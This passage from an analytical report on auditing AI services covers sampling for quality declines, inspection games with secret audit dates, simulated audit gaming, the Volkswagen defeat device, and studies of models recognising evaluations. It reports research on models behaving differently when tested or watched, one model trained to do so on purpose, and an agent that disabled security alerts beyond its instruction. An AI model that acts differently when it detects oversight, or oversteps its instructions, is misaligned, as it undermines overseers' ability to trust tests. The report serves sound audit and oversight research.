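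Public attention also came late. VentureBeat reports that screenshots of Laurenzo's post spread widely on 11 April. Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug the day before. An auditor who waits for complaints to become news may test a service that has already recovered.

### Complaints and ratings as a signal

Complaints can reveal problems in situations that nobody thought to test, such as a session resumed after lunch. In both of Anthropic's cases, they also included examples that helped engineers find the causes. But complaints can rise even when the service has not changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory of habituation, in which users get used to a tool that once seemed magical and start to notice its flaws.

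Complaints can be measured by pooling users' ratings. Benenson (2026), in *Introducing*, describes Code Canary, a service that asks programmers to spend ten seconds rating the code quality and the number of corrections they had to make. Because programmers choose whether to take part, the average may be too low or too high. This bias matters little when comparing averages over time, as long as the same kinds of people keep rating. But a viral complaint can lower the average by changing who rates, even if the tool hasn't changed.

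A provider can avoid this by asking for ratings after randomly chosen sessions and reporting how many users respond. Detecting a rise in bad ratings from 5 to 7 percent takes about 2,200 ratings before the rise and 2,200 after, a small number for a service with millions of users.

Good ratings can be misleading too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days, after users had posted many examples. The company later said that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update.

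Accuracy scores would not have shown this decline in behaviour, but a small test of the behaviour itself would have been enough to detect it. If a model's rate of praising bad plans rises from 10 to 20 percent, for example, an auditor needs only about 200 answers from each version to detect the increase.

### What a modest random sample would have caught

Suppose an auditor with access to a provider's records had examined one request from each of 300 random sessions a week, along with the rest of the session and its settings.

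| Decline | Would the sample have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong servers, early August 2025 | Yes, from routing records (91% chance in a week), but not from the answers |
| Wrong servers on Amazon's service, at the peak | Perhaps, from routing records (42% chance in a week) |
| Stray characters | Very likely, if at least 1% of answers had them |
| Most probable word dropped | Probably not, because single answers could look normal |
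| Lower default effort | Yes, from the recorded settings |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | Probably, if enough sessions had long pauses and reviewers read them in full |
| Instruction to keep messages short | Probably not from scores (14% chance if success fell from 80% to 77%) |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Probably, if reviewers graded answers for flattery |

An outside customer would have been worse at detecting these declines, because the two most reliable ways to catch them depend on routing records and settings that only the provider can see for other people's sessions.

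A comparison before release would have been a better way to detect the loss caused by the instruction to be brief than a larger sample of sessions. Anthropic eventually found the loss by running tests with and without individual lines of the system prompt. If 15 percent of tasks succeeded with one version of the prompt and failed with the other, such a comparison would need about 1,300 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point loss. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

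## What if the audited party knows when it will be inspected?

A provider that cuts quality on purpose can plan around inspection dates it knows in advance. If it serves a compressed copy of a model to save money and knows that the auditor tests on the first day of each quarter, it can switch back to the full model the night before. The switch often takes only minutes. The faults in Anthropic's services, by contrast, did not depend on when anyone tested them. Known dates also matter less for faults that nobody can repair in time, such as worn parts in a warhead.

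Mathematicians study this problem with *inspection games*. *Inspection games in arms control* defines them as models in which an inspector checks whether a party meets a legal obligation that it may want to break. An early example is Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the RAND Corporation. Its inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that could be nuclear tests. Dresher also considered whether the inspected party might tamper with the population to make a violation harder to find. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

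### Secret dates and known dates

Suppose an auditor can make 4 visits in 12 months, and the provider chooses the months in which it serves the worse model. A visit in a bad month always reveals the fault, but a visit in a good month reveals nothing about the others. If the auditor picks the four months at random and keeps them secret, the chance that v bad months all escape is:

> (12 − v)/12 × (11 − v)/11 × (10 − v)/10 × (9 − v)/9

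| Bad months | Escape with secret random dates | Escape with known dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 42% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 6 | 3% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 100% |

If the provider knows the inspection dates, it can serve the worse model for eight months of the year and never be caught. Secret dates make that nearly impossible, but they give little protection against a single bad month. They also can't make up for a weak test. If an inspection in a bad month detects the fault only half the time, a provider with three bad months has a 57 percent chance of going undetected, compared with 25 percent if the test always detects the fault.

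### When the provider can count the visits

Keeping the dates secret is not enough if the provider notices each visit. After the fourth and last visit of the year, it can degrade the model without risking another inspection before the year ends. With four random dates, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one month remains after the last visit.

Spreading the visits evenly makes this worse. If the auditor visits in one random month of each quarter, the provider knows after each visit that it is safe until the quarter ends. It gets an average of four safe months a year, compared with 1.6 when the auditor draws all four dates from the whole year.

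Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of Dresher's game in which the inspected party can count the visits. The auditor decides each month whether to visit, with a probability that depends on the n months and m visits left:

> p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

> s(n, m) = sum of (n choose i) × bᵐ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to m

Here "n choose i" is the number of ways to pick i months out of n, and b is the penalty for a detected violation divided by the gain from an undetected one. With 12 months, 4 visits and a penalty equal to the gain (b = 1), s(12, 4) is 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 = 794 and s(11, 3) is 232. The auditor should therefore visit in the first month with probability 232/794, or 29 percent, and then recalculate for the second month.

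| Penalty divided by gain (b) | Chance of a visit in month 1 | Chance that a month is left after the last visit | Average month of first visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 29% | 42% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 6.3 |

With b = 0, the formula gives the same result as drawing four dates at random. As the penalty rises, the auditor can save visits for later in the year, because even a small risk of a visit deters an early violation. At b = 10, a provider that cheats in the first month has a 91 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 9 percent chance of losing 10, so its expected gain is almost zero.

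This schedule is a poor choice against accidental faults, which no penalty can deter. If something breaks in January and stays broken, the auditor finds it in June on average, instead of in February or March. An auditor who worries about both kinds of fault can give up the fixed number of visits and inspect each month with a probability of one third. The provider then can't learn anything about future visits by counting past ones. Three bad months go undetected slightly more often (30 percent of the time), and the workload varies, with seven or more visits in about one year in 15 and none in about one year in 130.

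Von Stengel also proves that, if the penalty is proportional to the gain, the best schedule does not depend on how many violations the party plans or has already committed undetected. The auditor can therefore follow it without knowing what happened between visits. If the auditor publicly commits to the schedule's inspection probabilities, the party's best response is to obey the rules as long as any visits remain. So an auditor can safely publish its method for choosing dates, and may gain by doing so, as long as it keeps the dates themselves secret.

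### Short notice in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, combines planned inspections with short-notice ones. Its inspectors travel "sometimes at a moment's notice", according to the IAEA Bulletin (2022). Nuclear Engineering International describes radiation analysers that are well suited to unannounced inspections because they fit in a car or an aeroplane.

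Notice must be shorter than the time the inspected party needs to hide a violation. Moving nuclear material or heavy equipment takes time, but a provider may need only minutes to switch models, so even an hour's notice could be too long. Auditors who send questions to a public endpoint don't have to give any notice. Those who need internal records can request them for randomly chosen past dates. The provider can't prepare for this if it was required to keep records that it can't alter later.

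All this assumes that the auditor has access. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify the country's declared nuclear material, the greater the risk that it could not give any assurance about that material.

### A simulation of audits under European platform law

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to report regularly on how they moderate content. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates how a platform might manipulate such reports. The simulated platform reports a fairness score between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. The true score starts at 0.5 and varies at random, typically by about 0.02 per round.

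In each audited round, the auditor learns the true score and compares it with the reported one. The auditor raises an alarm if the gap is larger than:

> tolerance = 1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/n]

Here r is the reported score and n is the number of cases the platform says the score is based on. For a score of 0.5, the tolerance is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100.

Burnat and Davidson programmed five kinds of cheating:

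- *Fixed bias*: the platform adds 0.05 to every score.
- *Best of five*: it makes five noisy estimates and reports the highest, which adds about 0.045 on average.
- *Old figures*: it reports the score from two rounds earlier.
- *Small sample*: when the true score is below 0.40, it cuts the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 and adds 0.05 to the score.
- *Timed bias*: it looks up the audit dates and adds 0.05 only in the other rounds.

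They tried each of these against five audit policies. In the first three, the auditor audited once, every third round, or in four random rounds. In the fourth, it also audited every third round but raised an alarm at any sample below 500. In the fifth, it audited every fourth round until it found a gap above 0.04, then audited every round. The table shows the number of rounds before the one with the first alarm, averaged over 30 runs, so a result of 2 means that the auditor caught the platform in the third round on average.

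| Behaviour | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds | Every third round, minimum sample | Follow-up after suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Best of five | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Old figures | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Small sample | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
| Timed bias | never | never | never | never | never |

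The averages count a run without an alarm as 12, which especially raises the figures for old scores. In the small-sample row, the true score started at 0.30, so the platform used the trick in every round.

Every policy caught the fixed bias at its first audit, so the differences in that row depend only on when that audit took place. The random schedule's first audit came after 1.3 rounds on average, slightly earlier by chance than the expected 1.6. The random schedule did no better than the others against timed bias because the platform knew the "random" dates in advance.

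The small-sample trick works because the gap of 0.05 lies between the two tolerances. A gap below 0.031 would escape detection even if the auditor checked every round with full samples, and a gap above 0.098 would cause an alarm in any audited round. To detect a gap in between, the auditor has to audit the right round and require a large sample. None of the five policies ensures both when the platform knows the audit dates.

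The simulated auditor is unusually lenient, however. It compares the report with the true score and accepts a report that is 0.05 too high because the platform chose a small sample. A real auditor could base the tolerance on a larger sample of its own or combine several audits. Four audits of 100 cases each would give 400 cases and a tolerance of about 0.047 at a reported score of 0.35, so the gap of 0.05 would exceed the tolerance.

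Burnat and Davidson also measured harm by multiplying the gap by the number of people in the report and summing the results over the unaudited rounds. With fixed bias and an audit every third round, the total was 400. Follow-up after suspicion raised its first alarm two rounds later than that schedule, but it then audited every remaining round, which cut the total to 200.

With the small-sample trick and an audit every third round, the same measure fell to 39, but only because the platform had left most people out of its reports. The harm to those people came to 534. That harm was the same under all five policies, because an alarm about a small sample doesn't put the missing people back into the report.

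Burnat and Davidson used only synthetic data, with settings chosen to fit published statistics about the EU's database of moderation decisions. They describe the timed-bias result as a worst case because every schedule was public. They expect secret dates to defeat this behaviour but did not simulate them. With 4 audits on secret dates across 12 periods, a platform that cheated in eight periods would have a 0.2 percent chance of avoiding all four audits, but one that cheated in a single period would have a 67 percent chance.

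They also did not look for an equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's. The platform keeps using the same strategy even after the auditor has caught it. A real platform could combine tricks or learn from each audit, and a real auditor could adapt too.

### Does an old audit still cover an updated model?

Even an honest provider may want to update its model between audits. *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies which updates leave an audited property unchanged. Its main example is *statistical parity*, the difference between two groups in how often they get a positive decision. If a model approves loans for 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the difference is 10 percentage points.

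In this setting, the auditor receives a random sample of the model's decisions but doesn't know what kind of model made them. The owner tells the auditor which family of models the replacement will come from, such as neural networks of a certain size. In a *weak* audit, the auditor must find one model in this family whose difference between the groups is as close as possible to the current model's. In a *strong* audit, the auditor must find all such models, and the owner may then switch to any of them.

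An earlier version of the paper, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, shows that both kinds of audit are possible if the family contains a finite number of models. For a weak audit, halving the permitted error quadruples the sample size in the paper's bound, but adding models to the family increases that sample size slowly. With a 5 percent risk of failure, going from 1,000 possible models to a million increases it by about 58 percent.

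For infinite families, Ajarra and Basu introduce the *SP dimension*, which measures how many distinct ways the models in a family can treat the two groups. They prove that a weak audit is possible only if this dimension is finite. The SP dimension is never larger than the *VC dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a family of models is. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither kind of audit is possible. Intuitively, such a family always contains a model that agrees with the audited one on every case in the sample and treats everyone else differently.

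These results hold only if the owner truthfully describes the family of replacements and supplies a random sample from the model actually in use. They therefore do not protect against an owner who passes an audit and then secretly switches to another model. An older approach would forbid the owner from changing any decision in the audit sample, but Ajarra and Basu object that this prevents almost any meaningful update.

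The researchers ran small experiments on records of criminal defendants and of students, replacing a simple statistical model with a small neural network or a set of decision trees. With 1,000 cases, the estimated difference between the groups was off by 2.3 percentage points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students, both above their tolerance of 0.5 points. They leave language models to future work, so an auditor of a chatbot has no such theorem to rely on and should test again after an update.

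### Drawing dates that neither side can steer

Secret dates require trust in the auditor, who could choose convenient dates and call them random. The auditor and the provider can prevent this by drawing the dates together:

1. The auditor picks a long random number and publishes its *hash*, a short code that anyone can calculate from the number but nobody can turn back into it.
2. The provider publishes a random number of its own.
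3. A formula that both have agreed on turns the two numbers into dates. The auditor can calculate them at once, but the provider can't, because it has only one of the numbers.
4. At the end of the year, the auditor reveals the first number. Anyone can then check that it matches the hash and that the visits took place on the right dates.

Neither side can steer the result, because the auditor has to commit to a number before seeing the provider's. The auditor's number must be long enough that the provider can't find it by trying every possibility. If the auditor published only a hash of the dates, the provider could hash all 495 ways to choose 4 months from 12 and see which one matched.

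The auditor can use the same method to choose which servers or customer accounts to inspect. The auditor can also use it to decide each month separately whether to inspect, so that the provider can't predict visits by counting how many are left. The method can't stop one of the auditor's employees from telling the provider the dates. Secret dates also cost more than planned ones, because the auditor needs staff and a testing budget ready every month.

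### The price of minimum samples and follow-up visits

A minimum sample of 500 makes the small-sample trick much less useful but does not prevent it. At 500 cases, the tolerance for a score of 0.5 is 0.044, so a platform could report exactly 500 cases, add 0.04 to its score and pass. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 would take about 9,600 cases.

The burden falls mainly on small services. One with 300 real cases in a period would trigger an alarm every time, even if its report was accurate. Burnat and Davidson add that companies could challenge any particular minimum in court as arbitrary. The auditor could let small services combine several periods to reach the minimum, but would then take longer to detect a change.

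Follow-up audits have a similar problem if the threshold that triggers them is the same for every sample size. In the simulation, any gap above 0.04 led to an audit in every later round. An honest platform with a score near 0.5 would exceed that threshold by chance in about 1 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, but in about 42 percent of audits with 100 cases. The threshold should therefore be higher for small samples.

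Follow-up audits also depend on the first visits finding something. When the platform timed its bias to avoid scheduled audits, the simulated auditor saw no gap in its two scheduled audits and never added more. The platform cheated in the other ten rounds, and the harm reached 500, compared with 400 when the auditor visited every third round. An auditor can reduce this risk by making some early visits secret and random.

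Making alarms stricter also delays detection. When Burnat and Davidson modelled honest platforms with ordinary sampling noise, four audits at the 5 percent level raised at least one false alarm for 16.5 percent of them. Correcting for the number of audits cut this to 4 percent, but with an audit every third round, detecting the best-of-five trick then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7.

### Access that exposes secrets

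Giving an auditor more access makes it harder for a provider to cheat, but it can also expose information the provider has good reason to protect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) traces this conflict through nuclear arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The negotiations failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

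Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and simple arithmetic supports him. If there had been 100 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 3 percent chance of finding it and seven a 7 percent chance. Inspectors who could pick out the most suspicious tremors would have done better, but neither number of inspections would have made detection nearly certain.

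Daley applies this history to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. To verify it, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how busy they are and how they are connected. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work. Daley expects a vicious circle. Fear of spying would lead each side to limit access, and the remaining doubt would strengthen opponents of the agreement, who would demand even more intrusive checks.

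Audits of commercial models raise the same conflict on a smaller scale. Routing records would have been the best way to find Anthropic's server fault, but a competitor could also learn from such records how a company runs its service, and conversation logs contain users' private data. Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected party check what the inspectors collected and kept. For example, an auditor of an AI service might receive only the identity of the model and the settings behind each randomly chosen request, not the conversation. Daley considers it unproven that this separation would hold against a hostile state.

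He also calls for a fast way to challenge suspicious activity and for consequences after a violation, such as closer inspection. Speed matters because finding a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model is too late to prevent anything.

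## What if an inspection can be told apart from ordinary use?

Keeping inspection dates secret protects an audit only if nothing else reveals the inspection. A provider that can recognize the auditor's questions doesn't need to know the dates, because it can serve the good model to the auditor and a worse one to everyone else. The model itself may also behave differently when a question looks like a test.

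Either kind of recognition lowers the test's sensitivity. Suppose 10 percent of deployments are degraded, and the test would always reveal the fault in a degraded deployment that behaved as usual. The table shows the effect if degraded deployments sometimes behave well under inspection.

| Chance that a degraded deployment behaves well when tested | Sensitivity | Detection probability with 22 deployments | Deployments needed for 90% |
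|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 22 |
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 45 |
| 90% | 10% | 20% | 230 |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 2,302 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the audit gives a clean result whether or not anything is wrong, so the auditor learns nothing from that result, even with a sample of a million.

The middle rows are optimistic because they assume that each inspection has an independent chance of going unnoticed. If an auditor sends the same kind of question to every deployment, the inspections may all be recognizable, or none may be. If there is a 90 percent chance that the method is recognizable, the probability of detecting degradation can't exceed 10 percent, however large the sample. The auditor can't tell from clean results that the method was recognized, because sound deployments produce them too.

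### When only some queries reach the worse model

In a milder case, the provider sends a share f of all queries to a worse model without singling out the auditor. As with the rank test, the average difference shrinks with f and the required sample grows roughly as 1/f². Suppose the proper model gets 80 percent of questions right and the worse one 70 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the formula for comparing two success rates gives:

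| Share of queries sent to the worse model | Average accuracy | Answers needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 290 |
| 50% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 78% | 6,500 |
| 10% | 79% | 25,600 |

When substitution affects a tenth of the traffic, the auditor needs about 90 times as many answers as when it affects all of it, close to the hundredfold increase that 1/f² predicts. Partial substitution therefore makes an audit much larger but not impossible.

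If the provider also uses the worse model less often for the auditor's queries than for ordinary ones, the number of answers needed soon becomes impractical. For example, if the worse model answers 10 percent of ordinary queries but only 1 percent of the auditor's, each sample needs about 2.5 million answers.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that detected its own inspection. In September 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act with software in these cars. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

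The laboratory test measured emissions accurately, but only under a fixed procedure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice, which lists signals the software used, such as speed and steering-wheel position, that closely matched this procedure. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles. Testing all of these vehicles in the laboratory would not have exposed the software.

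In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found high on-road emissions from both older and newer Volkswagen diesels. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, their analysis raised the questions that led the EPA and California's regulator to the software. By 2014 the oldest affected cars, from model year 2009, had been on the road for about five years.

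The EPA then told all manufacturers that it would add evaluations to look for such devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). AI auditors can also compare results under test with results in ordinary use, but they will rarely find a fortyfold difference.

### Recognition by the provider or by the model

A provider can recognize an auditor by the account or by the pattern of queries. Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that providers serve different variants of a model depending on the query, but they did not observe this. An auditor can counter it by using an account and queries that look like any other customer's.

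That does not help if the model recognizes a test from its content, such as an artificial scenario or a tool that returns implausible data. This can happen even when the provider is honest, and it affects the developer's own tests as much as an outsider's.

Some research measures whether models can recognize tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of model use, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and programming sessions. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to assess the model. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 89 percent of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial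 families.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The scores also depend on the method, since a badly chosen set of questions lowered them by up to 0.08. Chinese models have this ability as well as American ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

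### How often models mention being tested

Other studies count how often a model writes, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research evaluation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of its runs on scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

These counts miss cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but according to the system card thezvi quotes, it could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention them. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that two measures conflicted for that model. It mentioned being in a test more often than recent models did, while data from the auditing tool Petri showed the reverse. Anthropic believed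 the Petri result was wrong.

Anthropic also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the other results on the card for the effect of recognition.

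Models recognize some tests far less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5 percent of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low recognition rates, but the researchers could read only part of most models' reasoning. An auditor therefore can't assume that the recognition rate from someone else's test applies to their own.

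### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognizing an inspection harms an audit only if the model then acts differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar real situations. The test checked whether a model working as a programming agent respects warnings, and the real cases came from anonymized Codex records. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

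If a degraded model behaved well whenever it wrote this, the 22 deployments in the first example would rise to between 53 and 141. But the six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. Their results depended on what they guessed the test was for. Attempts that correctly identified it as a test about warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, while those that took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions succeeded 22.8 percent of the time. In a further experiment, telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them a right or wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions.

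Recognition can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed faults, and it can distort comparisons over time. Suppose the model makes one of those two guesses on every attempt. If a new version guesses correctly 60 percent of the time instead of 40, its score rises by almost 8 points, although it may treat real warnings the same as before. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests with real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

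*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a model behaved better when told it was being tested, the effect that auditors usually fear. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of a tempting task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57 percent without it and 53 percent with it). An auditor who used the labelled task would therefore have greatly overestimated the improvement between the versions. The experiment covered only this one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

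Telling models that they might be monitored changes the behavior of some much more than others. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. They followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored than when told they would not be. The gap, averaged over 32 values such as sympathy and autonomy, ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models.

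An auditor who can't tell how much a model's recognition of the inspection affected the results may have to withhold a verdict. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Inspecting sessions that have already happened

A *blinded inspection* is one that neither the provider nor the model can tell apart from ordinary use. The surest way to achieve this is to draw sessions at random from records of past use. The provider and the model acted before the auditor chose the sessions, so nothing marked those sessions as inspections. If the model mistook a real session for a test, that does not distort the estimate, because the user still received the resulting behaviour.

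Reviewing records of ordinary use restores the test's sensitivity to any fault that shows in those records. It can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Infobae reports that a user at OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them.

Auditing past sessions requires access to private conversations, and the auditor depends on the provider to keep complete, unaltered records. Past sessions also contain few examples of rare dangers, such as requests for help with a weapon, so an auditor can't rely on them to learn how a model responds in those cases.

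### Replaying real conversations

Replay, the method Williams and colleagues used for GPT-5.4, lets an auditor test a model on realistic prompts before release. It requires users' permission and a developer willing to share conversations, but it doesn't require records of the new model in use.

Replay makes recognition harder but does not rule it out. Li and colleagues found that, to every model they tested, conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even after they removed up to nine of the last messages and had another model rewrite them. The older model's style evidently survives in the conversation, though this does not prove that models recognize replay itself. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family.

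Tools also make an inspection harder to disguise, because the auditor has to simulate their responses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulation among several methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, and that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An auditor therefore has to recheck the realism of old tests whenever the model changes.

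Tests can also be built from real incidents. OpenAI says that when it improved a model's results on such tests, the model also behaved more safely in production. That supports the method, but OpenAI is reporting on its own model and gives no figures.

### Buying access as an ordinary customer

An auditor who buys access anonymously and asks ordinary questions is hard for the provider to tell from other customers. This costs little more than the queries and exposes no user's data. However, the auditor sees no internal records, and the method isn't possible where the provider checks customers' identities or restricts the model to approved organizations.

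There is little evidence that disguising inspections as ordinary use works. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses real users' questions to make its test harder to detect, but does not try the test against a provider that knew the method. Hiding who is asking also doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test by its content.

### Comparing tested with untested behaviour

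Auditors can measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the Volkswagen comparison, grading tests and similar real sessions by the same rules. If the model misbehaves in 2 percent of tests and 5 percent of real sessions, auditors need about 585 of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If both rates are ten times lower, they need about 6,070 of each.

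The comparison shows whether to rely on the test, but doesn't make the test more sensitive. It needs the same access to private sessions as sampling past use, and a difference may come from badly matched tasks instead of recognition of the test. Adding a statement about testing to a random half of the test runs avoids the matching problem and needs no private data. However, it measures the response to an explicit statement, which may differ from the response to a subtle clue.

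### Examining the model's internals

A model's internal activations can show that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the activations of six open models separated test prompts from real ones with an area under the ROC curve above 0.7 for every model. This is well above chance but leaves many errors, and the classifier may be detecting the format of the prompts rather than anything that affects the model's choices.

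Developers can also alter a model's activations and observe how its behavior changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is direct evidence that the method can restore a test's sensitivity, but the researchers had created the fault themselves and knew how to look for it.

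For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts with the weights can do this work. As with checkpoints, the auditor also has to confirm that the weights being examined are the ones deployed.

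## What must an assurance claim state, and what do current rules require?

An auditor who has found nothing wrong can state how large a degradation the audit would have found, how soon and with what probability. That probability depends on conditions that the reader can't check unless the auditor states them too. A complete claim names nine things:

| The claim names | What could be wrong if it doesn't |
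|---|---|
| The population and the unit | "10 percent faulty" could mean deployments, customers or sessions |
| The size and kind of degradation | Readers may think that a search for a few broken deployments rules out a small decline in all of them |
| The detection probability | The audit may have had little chance of finding anything |
| The period | The fault may have begun after the last visit |
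| The test's sensitivity, and how the auditor measured it | The test may miss most of the faulty units it meets |
| The false-alarm rate | The provider can dismiss any alarm as noise |
| Who drew the sample | The provider may have steered the auditor away from bad units |
| Who knew the dates | The provider may have repaired the fault for the day |
| What the auditor could not reach | All the faults may be there |

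### An audit plan for 500 deployments

Suppose a provider runs 500 deployments of one model for business customers. An auditor wants to know whether a sizeable group of these deployments has begun to recommend drug doses above the approved maximum. A deployment counts as faulty if it does this in at least 2 percent of its answers to the auditor's questions.

The provider gives the auditor a list of its 500 deployments, which the auditor compares with billing records in case any are missing. The auditor can't enter the private networks where 25 of them run, which leaves a sampling frame of 475. The auditor plans to test 36 of these with 50 different questions each, which gives a 90 percent chance of detection if a tenth of the 475 (48, rounded up) are faulty.

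Sound deployments may also occasionally recommend an excessive dose. If they do so once in 10,000 answers, the 1,800 questions have a 16 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The auditor therefore asks any deployment that gives an excessive dose 200 new questions, and raises the alarm only if it gives another excessive dose. This reduces the chance of a false alarm to less than half a percent. The audit still catches 62 percent of the faulty deployments it tests, down from 64 percent without this second step.

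The auditor should measure that 62 percent sensitivity before the first visit. One way is to alter a copy of the model so that it shows the fault in 2 percent of its answers, and run the whole procedure on the copy many times. If the procedure catches the fault in 62 of 100 runs, the true sensitivity could be from 52 to 71 percent, and at 52 percent the audit's detection probability would be only 86 percent. With 1,000 runs at the same catch rate, the range narrows to 59 to 65 percent, which gives a detection probability between 89 and 92 percent.

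The auditor tests 12 deployments on one random day in each of January, February and March. The auditor and the provider choose the dates and deployments by the joint draw described earlier, and only two of the auditor's staff know the result in advance. Each month's 12 come from all 475 deployments, so one tested in January can be tested again in February. The auditor sends the questions through ordinary user accounts so that the provider does not notice the tests.

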